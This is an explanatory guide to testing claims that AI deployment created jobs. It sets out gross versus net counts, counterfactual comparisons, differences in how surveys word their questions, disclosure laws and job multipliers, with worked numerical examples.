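# How to check company claims about jobs created by AI deployment

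## What it means to say that AI created jobs

Companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) often state how many jobs it has created, as do think tanks and development agencies that favour the technology. Such a statement combines a count of jobs with a claim that they exist because of the deployment, meaning a firm's use of AI in its own work. Economists have long tested claims like this. They argued for years over whether the American retailer Walmart adds or removes jobs in the places where it opens stores, and most of the tools for checking AI claims are the ones they used there.

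ITIF is a US technology think tank that wants AI adoption to be a national priority. Its *New Evidence Contradicts Myth That AI Is Destroying Jobs* (2026) estimates that AI created about 119,900 jobs in 2024 and contributed to 12,700 layoffs. The difference between these figures, 107,200, does not measure the net gain in jobs, because employers also shrink by leaving posts empty when people quit, and the layoff figure excludes those posts.

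### Jobs announced, filled and "supported"

One AI project can produce several kinds of job figure at once. Capacity's *Amazon builds first Louisiana data centre with $12bn investment* (2026) reports that Amazon expected its new sites to create 540 full-time jobs at the data centres, support about 1,710 more in the community, and support up to 1,500 construction jobs. All of these were forecasts. The 540 jobs are filled only when people are on a payroll, which an outsider can check a few years later. The construction jobs end when the building work does. The 1,710 jobs probably can't ever be checked against a list of names, because figures of that kind normally come from a model. Adding the three figures gives 3,750, but that total mixes different kinds of job. Public money can depend on these distinctions. Louisiana Economic Development's *Amazon Selects Louisiana for $12 Billion Data Center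 Campuses* confirms that the state offered Amazon a package of incentives to win the project.

"Supported" has a fairly exact meaning in economic statistics. Rasmussen (2026), in *Jobs Supported by Exports Methodology*, sets out how the US Commerce Department counts the jobs behind American exports. The starting point is a set of national tables that record what each industry buys from every other. From these Rasmussen derives how much each industry must produce, directly and as a supplier to others, to deliver a million dollars' worth of a given product. Multiplying by each industry's ratio of workers to output gives a table of labour requirements, L. The number of jobs is then

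J = LX,

where X is the value of exports of each product. A part-time job counts the same as a full-time one.

The multiplication doesn't account for what those workers would be doing if the exports stopped. J is the labour embodied in the goods, and it can fall even when the value of exports rises. *Jobs Supported by Exports 2023* (KurtzFreilich and Rasmussen, 2026) puts the 2023 total at almost 9.8 million jobs, about 80,000 fewer than the year before, although the value of exports rose by 1.1 percent. The total fell because productivity and export prices changed the number of jobs per dollar of exports, not because selling more abroad destroyed jobs. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, describes the same estimates in *International Trade and Jobs* as jobs "supported—not created" by exports.

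Companies use the word "supported" more loosely. In early 2005, The Retail Bulletin reported that Lee Scott, then Walmart's chief executive, said his company supported more than 3.5 million supplier jobs. Walmart had spent $137.5 billion with US suppliers in 2004, so Scott's figure implies about 25,000 jobs per billion dollars. The Commerce Department's ratio for exports in 2023 was 3,894 jobs per billion dollars. Prices and productivity rose between those years, but not by a factor of six. My best guess is that Scott's figure included everyone who worked for a firm that sold to Walmart, even staff who served its other customers.

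### Gross jobs and net jobs

Scott's speech followed an advertising campaign in January 2005, when Walmart placed more than 100 full-page newspaper advertisements to answer its critics (Associated Press, *Wal-Mart launches drive to rebut criticism on worker pay*, News On 6, 2005). The advertisements took the form of a letter from Scott, who wrote that "we plan to create more than 100,000 new jobs in the United States" that year. Neumark, Zhang and Ciccarella quoted the promise in *The effects of Wal-Mart on local labor markets* (2008) and noted in a footnote that, if Scott meant gross jobs, Walmart could keep its word and still destroy more jobs than it created.

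Gross jobs are positions added at the employers a claim covers, without subtracting jobs lost elsewhere. If a new store hires 300 people and nearby shops lay off 350, the company can truthfully claim to have added 300 gross jobs, even though the town has 50 fewer jobs overall.

By its own count, Walmart kept the promise. A year later it announced that it had created more than 125,000 jobs in 2005, according to Chain Store Age's *Wal-Mart Created More Than 125,000 Jobs in 2005* (2006). Scott repeated the 125,000 in Wal-Mart's *2006 Annual Report* (2006) without calling it gross or net. The company's filings with US securities regulators make it hard to read as a net figure, even for Walmart alone. Wal-Mart's *Form 10-K* (2005) put its US workforce at approximately 1.3 million on January 31, 2005, and its *Form 10-K* (2006) gave approximately 1.3 million again for January 31, 2006. If Walmart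 rounded both numbers to the nearest hundred thousand, its US headcount grew by less than 100,000 between the two dates. It may have rounded them differently, or the 125,000 may have counted new posts at new and enlarged stores and left out posts that disappeared at others.

Walmart's workforce abroad rose from about 410,000 to about 500,000 over the same year. More than half of that increase came from buying one retail chain in Brazil and taking majority control of another in Japan, which brought in 50,000 employees. Those people already had their jobs, so the acquisitions raised Walmart's headcount without adding to total employment.

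Gross and net job figures also differ for a whole country. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) defines gross job gains as all jobs added at workplaces that opened or expanded, and gross job losses as all jobs lost at workplaces that closed or shrank. In the three months to June 2025, private employers in the United States gained 7,598,000 jobs and lost 7,893,000 by these measures, a net loss of 295,000. Every employer that contributed to the gains could still have truthfully announced its hiring.

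Gross job gains also depend on whether statisticians count by site or by firm. A company that adds 500 jobs at one site and cuts 700 at another has a gross gain of 500 when counted by site and none when counted by firm. The Bureau publishes both versions, and its firm-level totals are lower for this reason.

The Bureau's "net change" is the difference in employment between two dates, so it doesn't measure how much of the change AI caused. The net jobs due to an AI deployment are total employment in a stated area and period minus what it would have been without the deployment.

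### What would have happened anyway

Economists call the world without the deployment the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so every figure for net jobs contains an estimate. A deployment can reduce employment even if total employment rises afterward, because employment might otherwise have risen faster. Neumark and colleagues gave this warning about their own results on Walmart, which other economists dispute. Retail employment was growing throughout the period they studied, and they asked how much it would have grown if the stores had not opened.

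Evidence against a company can have the same flaw. In a survey of small retailers in five Nebraska communities, 53 percent reported that Walmart's arrival had hurt their revenues and 19 percent that it had helped. Neumark and colleagues objected that surveys like this have no control group, so they cannot separate Walmart's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

Here is an invented example with numbers. A firm of 10,000 people deploys AI. A year later it employs 11,000, and it claims that AI created 1,000 jobs. Similar firms that did not deploy AI grew by 6 percent over the same year. If the first firm would have grown like them, it would have reached 10,600 without AI, and the comparison leaves 400 jobs:

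(11,000 − 10,000) − (6% × 10,000) = 1,000 − 600 = 400.

This calculation is a difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the treated group (here, the firm that deployed AI) and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. Using changes instead of levels removes fixed differences between the groups, such as one firm always having been bigger. Subtracting the comparison group's growth removes the effect of anything that affected both, such as a boom or a rise in interest rates. The remainder is the effect of AI only if the firm would also have grown by 6 percent without it. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of comparison group. If the similar firms had grown by 12 percent, the same 1,000 extra staff would have produced an estimate of minus 200 jobs.

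That assumption often fails because of selection, the bias that arises when firms or places that adopt something, or are chosen by a company, were going to grow anyway. Walmart probably favoured towns where it expected retail sales to grow. Neumark and colleagues pointed out that employment in such towns could rise after a store opened even if the store itself reduced it.

The same doubt applies to firms that adopt AI. The payment-card company Ramp and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs followed 21,559 US firms and found that the heaviest spenders on AI increased their headcount by 10.2 percent in the two years after adoption. The headline of the PYMNTS report, *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*, presents AI as the cause. Yet many of the adopters were fast-growing companies with venture capital behind them, according to WICPA's *Research suggests jobs may be safer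 at companies that embrace AI* (2026), an article from an accountants' institute. If they were already growing faster than other firms before they bought any AI, there is good reason to doubt that AI explains their later growth. The next steps for the invented firm's 400 jobs are to account for its growth before it adopted AI and then to count the jobs lost at its rivals, and each will lower the figure further.

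### How AI can change employment

The most familiar way AI affects employment is by taking over tasks. The firm then needs fewer people for the same output, so it lays staff off or stops replacing those who leave. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost and Those It May Disrupt* separates this substitution from augmentation, where AI does part of a job and a person still supplies the judgement. It finds that employment is rising in roles AI is more likely to augment, but that AI is a modest net drag on the US labour market overall.

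AI can also let a firm produce more. Aaron Chatterji, chief economist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued at a European Central Bank forum that people may buy more of something when its price falls, if demand is elastic, meaning that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by more than 1 percent. But sales may have to rise a lot before a firm needs more staff. If the invented firm's staff need a fifth less time for each order, the firm must fill 25 percent more orders just to keep 10,000 people busy, and it needs to hire only beyond that point. New kinds of work may also add jobs. A 2026 research review published by Brookings, a policy institute in Washington, notes that new occupations added to employment in earlier waves of technology, particularly where the innovations augmented workers.

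The firm may take some of the extra orders from competitors, whose employment then falls. Economists call this business stealing. The growing firm's payroll records include the jobs it gained but not the jobs its competitors lost, so a study that covers only adopting firms can find strong job growth even when the economy has gained no jobs overall.

Fourth, AI deployment takes computing power, so it creates work at suppliers, for the people who build and run data centres, generate electricity and maintain the equipment. Estimates of these jobs usually rest on the same industry tables as the export figures, and are known to be incomplete. NLR, a US national energy laboratory, warns in *Limitations of JEDI Models* that its job calculators for energy projects give gross figures, which leave out any change in electricity prices that a project causes and any other activity that it displaces. Both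 omissions matter for a data centre that draws heavily on a local grid.

Finally, AI can make a service cheaper, which leaves customers with more money to spend on other things. ITIF relies on this effect when it argues that rising demand in other sectors will offset job losses in legal services. The argument is reasonable, but it is the hardest to check, because no employer's records connect a new waiter's job to the money a customer saved on a will. The new waiter may not be the paralegal who lost a job, and may live in another state.

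### The order of the checks

A claim is easiest to test in an order that begins with the cheapest work.

1. Restate the claim. Fix the employer, the area and the dates, and establish whether the jobs are announced, filled or supported, and gross or net. Walmart projected more than 100,000 new US jobs in its advertisement and, in Wal-Mart's *2005 Annual Report* (2005), more than 120,000 worldwide, so even a correct number can end up attached to the wrong area.
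2. Test the arithmetic. Compare the claimed number with payroll counts before and after, and take out any employees who arrived through an acquisition. Many claims need no economics beyond this.
3. Test the comparison. Ask which firms or places stand in for the counterfactual, and whether they were growing at the same rate before the deployment.
4. Widen the count to rivals, suppliers and the rest of the area that the claim covers.
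5. Weigh the source. Brookings warns that companies under pressure to show what they are doing with AI have an incentive to credit it with too many of their decisions, and that applies to hiring as well as to layoffs. Neumark and colleagues left studies sponsored by Walmart, its competitors and union groups out of their review altogether. This step comes last because a sponsor's interest is a reason to go through the other four more carefully, and cannot by itself make a number wrong.

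## Turning a company's statement into a claim that can be checked

Amazon expects AI to reduce some roles and to bring entirely new categories of jobs into being, according to a company spokesperson in Herrera's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026). No payroll record could ever contradict that statement, because it has no number and no date in it, and the new jobs could be at Amazon or anywhere else. To make a statement like this testable, a checker needs answers to these questions:

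- Which jobs does it cover? The count could take in employees, contractors or full-time equivalents, which add part-time hours together into full-time posts. Two half-time hires are two employees but one full-time equivalent. Contractors matter because a firm can cut them without touching its payroll. Ryan Stevens, an economist at Ramp, found that firms that had spent heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT's release later cut that spending and bought more AI. A firm like that could report a growing headcount while paying for less human work.
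- Where are the jobs? A worldwide total can rise while the total in the country or town under discussion falls.
- From what date does the count run? Amazon cut about 30,000 jobs between the end of 2025 and the start of 2026. If it counted new jobs from the spring of 2026, refilling some of those posts would look like job creation.
- What is the comparison? Herrera writes that the lighter AI spenders in the Ramp and Revelio study had no headcount growth at all. The study's actual estimate is that they grew about as fast as similar firms that had not yet adopted AI. Before adoption, the typical firm in that group was growing by 5.4 percent a year.
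- Which use of AI counts? A firm may mean a chatbot subscription, software that it builds for customers, or a data centre.

### Two statements rewritten

Amazon's forecast could be restated as: "In December 2028 Amazon will employ at least N people in the United States in occupations that it did not employ in December 2025, and it would not have employed them without its own use of AI." The dates and the country are invented for this example, and only Amazon could supply N. An outsider with access to job titles could test the first half of the claim. Testing the second half requires an estimate of how many of these people Amazon would have employed without using AI. Even a correct N would be a gross figure, because it does not subtract the roles that Amazon expects to lose.

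Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Fortune that firms that use AI and did not overhire during the pandemic are "continuing to grow". His study with Simon and Stevens, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), supports a more specific claim. It covers US firms that pay their bills through Ramp and have adopted AI, and it estimates their staff numbers from online professional profiles. The third that spent most on AI per employee, 1,664 firms, had on average 10.2 percent more staff in the two years after adoption than similar firms that had not yet adopted. The study found no detectable difference for the other 3,969 adopters.

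The rewritten version also shows that "heavy" spending was small. Firms in the top group spent an average of $33.67 per employee per month in their first three months and had about 27 employees, so a typical bill was around $900 a month. The claim is therefore about small firms, not large corporations rebuilding themselves around AI.

Some statements read as claims about AI only because of where they appear. In the same article, Herrera mentions that Alphabet has reportedly told investors it plans to increase its headcount. Readers can check that against the company's next annual filing, but it isn't a claim about AI, and a company that sells advertising and cloud computing has plenty of other reasons to hire.

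### What counts as using AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of firms were using AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share had reached 24.6 percent by early October. Surveys of executives give far higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms actively use AI. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put the US figure at 78 percent in November 2025.

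Allen (2026) explains in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that the Census Bureau's 18 percent AI adoption rate for the end of 2025 is a share of firms, while the Atlanta Fed's 78 percent approximates the share of workers whose employer has adopted AI. Firms with 250 or more employees use AI the most, and they make up 0.9 percent of US firms but employ 56 percent of the workers.

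Differences in samples and units of analysis can't explain most of the gap, though Allen thinks they are probably the biggest reason for it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's own answers by employment and gets 32 percent, which closes 14 points of a 60-point gap. The rest probably comes from differences in the questions and in who answers them. Allen notes that around a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to report that it does.

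The wording of a survey question can greatly change the reported share of firms using AI. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed this to "in any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the share of firms with at least 250 employees answering yes rose from about 12 percent in September 2025 to about 30 percent by February 2026. Most of that jump probably reflects the new question, so it is weak evidence that large firms rushed to adopt AI that winter. The wording changed again on October 19, 2026, when the Bureau began to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

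Payment records avoid the problem of wording. Kharazian and colleagues count a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 a month on AI vendors. This dates adoption to a specific month, but it misses free tools, AI features in software the firm already pays for, and subscriptions that employees buy themselves. A firm also continues to count as an adopter after it cancels every subscription. Licence records, such as GitHub's contracts for its coding assistant, date adoption from a purchase and also miss anything bought elsewhere.

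A job estimate depends partly on how AI use is measured. Suppose that AI raises employment by 1 percent at firms that use it. For every 100 million workers, that means 320,000 jobs if 32 percent of them are counted as working at such firms and 780,000 if 78 percent are. A rough total like this can therefore more than double with no additional hiring.

Misclassifying AI users as non-users can hide part of AI's effect on employment. If AI raises employment by 4 percent at every firm that uses it, but half of the supposed non-users also use it, AI raises employment in the comparison group by 2 percent and the measured difference is only 2 percentage points. Dating adoption too late can also hide gains. If adoption is dated from a firm's first payment for AI, but staff had already used free tools for a year, any early gains fall in the "before" period and look like growth the firm would have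 had anyway.

### Employment records an outsider can use

Once the claim is precise, the checker needs a headcount that the company did not prepare for its press release.

| Record | Coverage | Delay | What outsiders can't see | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual company filings | Employees of listed companies, often worldwide | Two to three months after the financial year | Most detail by site or state | Rounding, acquisitions |
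| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | More than 95 percent of US jobs | About half a year | Individual firms, and cells that would reveal one | Wrong industry code or location |
| County Business Patterns | Most private workplaces with employees, for one pay period in March | About two years | Individual firms, and cells with fewer than three workplaces | Noise added to protect employers |
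| Payroll-processor data | The processor's clients | Days or weeks | Client-level records | Clients differ from other firms, and they come and go |
| Histories built from online profiles | People with public profiles | Some months before the data settle | Raw records, unless they pay | Late updates, uneven coverage by occupation |

For a listed company, a filing is the best place to start because it gives the company's total headcount. That total is often too coarse to show a modest change. Walmart, for example, reported about 1.3 million US employees two years in a row.

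The Bureau of Labor Statistics builds the Quarterly Census from the reports that employers file for unemployment insurance, so it is close to a full count and has no sampling error. It leaves out independent contractors and the self-employed. The Bureau also withholds figures that would reveal a single employer's data, which causes the most trouble where AI claims are easiest to tie to a place. A rural county with one huge data centre may have only one large employer in that industry, so the Bureau will probably withhold the county's figure for it. The checker can use figures for the whole state instead, but a few hundred new jobs are hard to tell apart from ordinary ups and downs at that level.

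The Census Bureau's County Business Patterns has kept a consistent design for decades, and economists on both sides of the Walmart dispute relied on it. It is much less useful for checking a recent claim. Data to test a claim about hiring in 2026 won't be available until about 2028, and jobs created by a deployment that began in April won't appear until the following March's count.

Payroll processors such as ADP see pay records almost at once and in great detail. Brookings describes a study that used ADP's records to compare workers by age and occupation and found that employment fell more for young workers in jobs more exposed to AI. Another study, based on the government's much smaller household survey, found that unemployment rose less for workers in exposed occupations. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they measure different outcomes for different groups,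 but the survey's smaller size limits what it can show about narrow age groups. Outsiders usually can't look up a named company in ADP's data, so it is better for testing claims about an industry than about one company.

Revelio Labs assembles job histories from millions of public profiles, so it can estimate monthly headcount even for firms that publish nothing. People often update their profiles late, so Kharazian and colleagues ended their data in February 2026 for a paper dated June. Revelio reweights the profiles because people in some occupations and industries are more likely to have one. As evidence that this works, Kharazian and colleagues cite validation exercises against labour market benchmarks, but the only one they name is Revelio's own statistical series. An independent check would be stronger evidence. Estimates for small firms need particular caution, since one missing profile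 at a company of 27 people lowers the unweighted headcount by almost 4 percent.

### Disclosure rules and what they have yielded

These records all count workers, but none shows why anyone was hired or dismissed. Lawmakers have tried to find out by asking employers.

In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers that give notice of a mass layoff whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Employers answer by ticking a box and naming the technology. The National Law Review reported that more than 160 companies filed notices over the first year or so, and none cited AI or automation. That record seems unlikely to be complete. In a Census Bureau survey that winter, 2 percent of firms said AI had reduced their employment in the previous six months (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). At that rate, about three of the 160 would have ticked the box, even if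 firms with layoffs were no more likely than others to be replacing staff with AI. Nationally, employers cited AI for 54,694 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Companies may be more willing to attribute job cuts to AI when speaking to investors than on a government form.

Connecticut's rule on job losses took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed another on September 30. It takes effect in July 2027 and will require the state to publish a summary every quarter. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the existing penalties unchanged. These rules cover only job losses, so they can't be used to test a claim that AI created jobs.

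The federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would cover hiring too. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced it on November 5, 2025. Listed companies and federal agencies would report each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or begun to retrain because of AI, and how many vacant posts they had decided not to fill. The Labor Department would publish the data within 60 days of the quarter's end and could extend the requirement to large private companies. Members of the House introduced a companion bill in June 2026, but Giella still listed the proposal among pending bills on December 3, so it has produced no data. In April Warner's office also proposed the *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), a voluntary scheme for sharing aggregated data on AI use.

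The figure for unfilled posts would close a gap in layoff counts, but the bill is weak on causation. It covers hires that are "substantially due to the incorporation of artificial intelligence" without defining "substantially due to". Each company would in effect have to estimate how many people it would have hired without AI, so two firms with identical hiring could file different numbers. The bill also sets no penalty for a wrong answer. The Labor Department would have to analyse the "net impact" twice a year, but subtracting reported layoffs from reported hires would still miss jobs lost at rivals that don't report or don't know why they lost customers.

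New York's legislature passed a broader reporting bill, the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026. Listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report annually on jobs lost and created because of AI, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to act on the bill in early September. The bill also asks for hours added and hours cut, which the federal bill does not list. A checker could use those figures to see whether a company that reports more jobs is paying for more work or has only split the same work among more people.

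## Checking figures built from surveys, trends, job adverts and multipliers

Until laws like these yield data, nearly every published total of AI jobs will come from a survey, a trend line, a count of job adverts or titles, or a multiplier. Each method has its own sources of error, and people who use them seldom compare firms that deployed AI with similar firms that did not.

### Surveys that ask whether AI created jobs

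Snowflake (2026), which sells data and AI software, announced in March that 77 percent of organisations had seen AI create jobs and 46 percent had seen it eliminate jobs. Among the 2,050 business and technology leaders surveyed, 42 percent said AI had only created jobs, 11 percent said it had only eliminated roles and 35 percent said it had done both. Snowflake counted the 35 percent in both figures, so they add up to 123 percent. Among those who said both, 69 percent judged the overall effect positive, so about 66 percent of all respondents (42 + 0.69 × 35) reported a net gain.

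That is a share of organisations, and turning it into a number of jobs requires knowing how many each organisation added or cut. If, among 100 invented firms, 77 each hired two AI specialists and 46 each cut ten customer-service posts, the headline would match Snowflake's, but employment would fall by 306 jobs.

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected employment at their own firm over the past three years, and more than 90 percent said it had made no difference. (The share was over 80 percent in the first version of the paper, and some articles may still carry that figure.) In Snowflake's survey, 88 percent reported some effect. The two surveys took place only a few months apart, in the second half of 2025 and the following January, so timing can't explain much of the gap.

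The questions probably explain some of the difference. A firm of 5,000 people that hires three AI engineers can truthfully tell Snowflake that AI created jobs and tell a central bank that AI had no effect on its employment. The respondents also differ. Everyone in Snowflake's survey influences what their organisation spends on AI, so many of them were in effect judging their own purchases. The central banks and universities behind the other survey recruit a broad sample of firms, and the American and British teams phone executives to confirm their identity and do not pay them. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80 percent of respondents in paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups were impostors. Snowflake's description of its method does not mention payment or identity checks.

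Their survey has a weakness too, because its estimates depend on values the researchers chose. Executives picked one of five answers, from a loss of more than 5 percent to a gain of more than 5 percent. The researchers counted a large change as 7.5 percent, a small one as 2.5 percent and no change as zero. On that scale, AI had lowered employment at US firms by 0.09 percent, or 90,000 jobs for every 100 million workers. The forecasts depend on these values much more than that estimate does. Executives in the four countries expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, which the researchers translate into about 1.75 million jobs. Some 8 percent of firms expected a large loss. If those firms meant 15 percent instead of 7.5, the average forecast would pass 1 percent and the 1.75 million would rise in proportion.

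Yotzov and colleagues point out that the panels also leave out firms that do not exist yet, so they miss any jobs AI creates at new companies. Answers also vary with rank. US executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.2 percent over three years, while US employees expected it to add 0.5 percent.

A survey can compare firms that use AI with firms that don't and still be reported under a misleading headline. Tom's Hardware's *AI creates jobs, data from bank survey shows* (2026) reports that European Central Bank economists found no significant difference overall in job creation and destruction between the two groups. The headline is based on a narrower result, that firms using AI on a large scale were 4 percent more likely to be hiring. A firm counts as hiring even if it hires only one person, so this figure does not estimate how many jobs were created.

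### Growth above a trend

In September 2026 The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* estimated that AI had created around one million jobs in America. Employment in five industries at the centre of the data-centre boom, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing, had risen since 2023 by about 320,000 more than wider trends in construction and manufacturing would suggest. Engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists had added about 730,000 jobs since 2022 beyond the growth of professional employment as a whole, bringing the total to 1.05 million.

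The Economist acknowledges that AI did not create all of these jobs, since grid upgrades and other factory building also need electricians. But its round figure of one million allows for only about 50,000 jobs from all other causes.

The arithmetic behind such a figure is short. If a group of occupations had E₀ jobs in the starting year and has E₁ now, and the benchmark grew by a share g in between, then

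excess = E₁ − E₀ × (1 + g).

The analyst chooses both the starting year and g. The numbers below are invented, and the first row is deliberately close to The Economist's 730,000. A group of occupations has 10.0 million jobs in 2022, 10.6 million in 2023 and 11.4 million in 2026.

| Start | Trend line | Expected in 2026 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | All professional jobs, up 7 percent | 10.70 million | 700,000 |
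| 2023 | All professional jobs, up 5 percent | 11.13 million | 270,000 |
| 2022 | The group's own earlier growth, 3 percent a year | 11.26 million | 145,000 |

Moving the start by one year removes more than half of the "AI jobs". ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so a count that begins early in that year includes hiring that generative AI can hardly have caused. The last row matters at least as much, because software and data jobs were probably growing faster than other professions long before 2022, and comparing them with all professional jobs attributes that older difference to AI. An analyst defending the figure should run the same calculation on a period before ChatGPT, such as 2015 to 2019. If the result is also several hundred thousand excess jobs, the method is measuring the growth of software.

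AI can also raise the excess by destroying jobs elsewhere in the benchmark. If AI cut employment in other professions, so that professional jobs as a whole grew by 5 percent from 2022 instead of 7, the expected figure in the first row would drop to 10.5 million and the excess would rise to 900,000, even though the group had gained no extra jobs. The construction figure has the same problem when an electrician leaves house-building for a data centre, because the move adds a job to one side of the comparison and removes one from the other.

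The Economist compares its estimated gain of a million jobs with roughly 200,000 layoffs that employers have attributed to AI since mid-2023. It measures gains as growth above trend but counts losses only when an employer publicly attributes layoffs to AI, which is a much narrower measure. It also reports that customer-service employment has fallen by about 10 percent since January 2023, or 100,000 jobs for every million, and that the number of secretaries and administrative assistants has fallen by roughly 15 percent. A consistent method would compare these occupations with a trend too. AI would not explain the whole shortfall, since typists and secretaries were in decline well before chatbots, but the same caution applies to crediting AI with the growth in software jobs.

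Two other counts are of similar size. Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, puts "AI jobs" at about 1 percent of professional jobs, or on the order of one million. LinkedIn, the professional network, counts roughly 640,000 new AI-specific jobs in America between 2023 and 2025. The agreement is weaker than it looks. Levanon's million excludes construction workers, so the comparable figure is the 730,000. His database also relies mostly on LinkedIn career histories, so his count and LinkedIn's are not independent.

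### Job adverts and job titles

ITIF (2025) estimates that 119,900 jobs were created in 2024. It says more than 8,900 of them were staff hired to develop, train and operate AI models, and over 110,000 were construction jobs at data centres, at roughly 1,500 on-site workers for each large centre. Seventy-four data centres at 1,500 workers each make 111,000, and adding 8,900 gives exactly 119,900. If ITIF calculated the total this way, 93 percent of it is an assumed number of workers per site multiplied by the number of sites, not a count of people.

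The assumption is generous, because Amazon promised "up to" 1,500 construction jobs in Louisiana, which suggests that 1,500 is the peak crew size. If the average crew over a year is half as large, ITIF's total falls to 64,400. ITIF says a build can take up to three years, so repeating the calculation each year and adding the results will count some workers three times.

Subtracting ITIF's 12,700 layoffs from the 8,900 AI staff leaves a loss of 3,800 jobs. That isn't a good estimate either, because both numbers are incomplete, but it shows that the surplus comes entirely from construction jobs. Most offices and shops that use AI will never employ construction workers. ITIF also argues in the same article that technology has no effect on overall employment after about two years of adjustment. If so, most of the 119,900 jobs moved from elsewhere in the economy.

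LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (2026) reports 1.3 million new AI jobs worldwide between 2023 and 2025. Its US figure of about 640,000 is equivalent to more than 200,000 a year, over twenty times ITIF's 8,900. Much of the difference comes from what each counts as an AI job. The biggest group in LinkedIn's worldwide total is 774,000 data annotators, who label examples for AI systems to learn from and judge the systems' answers. LinkedIn presents the 1.3 million as a wave of "highly skilled jobs", but six in ten are annotation jobs, which range from expert work to piecework by the hour.

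It is also unclear whether LinkedIn counted jobs or job adverts. Its report uses "new jobs" in one place and "job opportunities" in another. CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* describes the American figure of 639,000 as a count of job postings, and a press report that Human Progress quotes also traces it to job-posting data. The Economist describes it as a count of jobs. An advert may lead to one hire, many or none, and an employer may repost it each month until someone suitable applies. A checker should ask LinkedIn how many of the adverts led to someone starting work, and whether it subtracted people who left.

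The description of a figure can change when other sources repeat it. LinkedIn reports that data centres created over 600,000 net new jobs worldwide in a year, on and off site. The World Economic Forum (2026) called these "AI-enabled data centre jobs", although data centres also store photographs, run payrolls and stream films.

Even a count of real people can mislead if it goes by job title. Suppose a software company renames 450 of its software engineers "AI engineers" and hires 50 more. It now has 500 more AI engineers but only 50 more staff. The State of AI, a news site, gives the example of a data engineer who becomes an AI engineer "without changing desks". It adds that an annual tally of AI workers attributed a 50 percent jump in its 2025 edition to employers redeploying and retraining existing staff. The renamed engineers may well do different work, but renaming them adds no jobs.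 The remedy is to count everyone in the new role and in the occupations they could have moved from. If the number of AI engineers rose by 500 while the number of other engineers fell by 450, the net gain is 50 jobs.

People also rename jobs they have already left. In *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026) compared monthly copies of American users' LinkedIn profiles from 2020 to 2026. About one in five users had edited the title or description of a past job, and the median edit came more than four years after the person had left. Among AI product managers, the share was 71 percent. Profiles copied in 2026 used terms such as "AI" and "GPT" about 30 percent more often in their entries for 2022 jobs than the same profiles had in 2022.

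Whether this inflates or shrinks a jobs figure depends on the method. Suppose 100,000 people described their work in AI terms in 2022 and 160,000 did in 2026. An analyst who uses only the 2026 profiles will count 130,000 for 2022 and report growth of 30,000 instead of 60,000. But an analyst who counts every job with an AI title that began between 2023 and 2025 will include jobs that were ordinary software posts at the time, so the total will be too high. Using copies of the profiles from each year avoids both errors, and Revelio Labs, which supplied the data, holds them.

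### How a multiplier produces jobs

The industry tables behind the export figures can also produce a multiplier, the number of further jobs assumed to follow from each direct job. For a hypothetical data centre with 100 permanent staff, the estimate of further jobs would be 100 times the multiplier.

1. The direct jobs are the 100 people on its payroll.
2. The centre buys security, repairs and cleaning from local firms that need 60 workers to supply them. Those firms buy from others, and each round is a quarter the size of the one before: 60 + 15 + 3.75 and so on, which adds up to 60 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 80 supplier jobs.
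3. The 180 workers so far spend their pay in the area. If each one's spending supports 0.3 of a local job, and those new workers spend in turn, the household-spending jobs are 54 + 16.2 + 4.9 and so on, or 54 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 77.

That makes 157 further jobs, a multiplier of 1.57. A real model does this calculation for hundreds of industries at once. Let A be the table of what each industry buys from every other per dollar of its own output, and f the new spending. Total output is f + Af + A²f + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹f, where I is the identity matrix. Modellers then convert output to jobs using each industry's ratio of workers to output, as with exports. To include household spending, they add households to the table as one more industry, which sells labour and buys goods such as groceries.

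Small changes in the inputs can change the job estimate substantially. If each worker's spending supports 0.2 of a local job instead of 0.3, the household-spending jobs fall from 77 to 45. If the centre buys its repairs from a firm two states away, most of the supplier jobs are outside the area. The servers, the most expensive thing in the building, almost always come from elsewhere.

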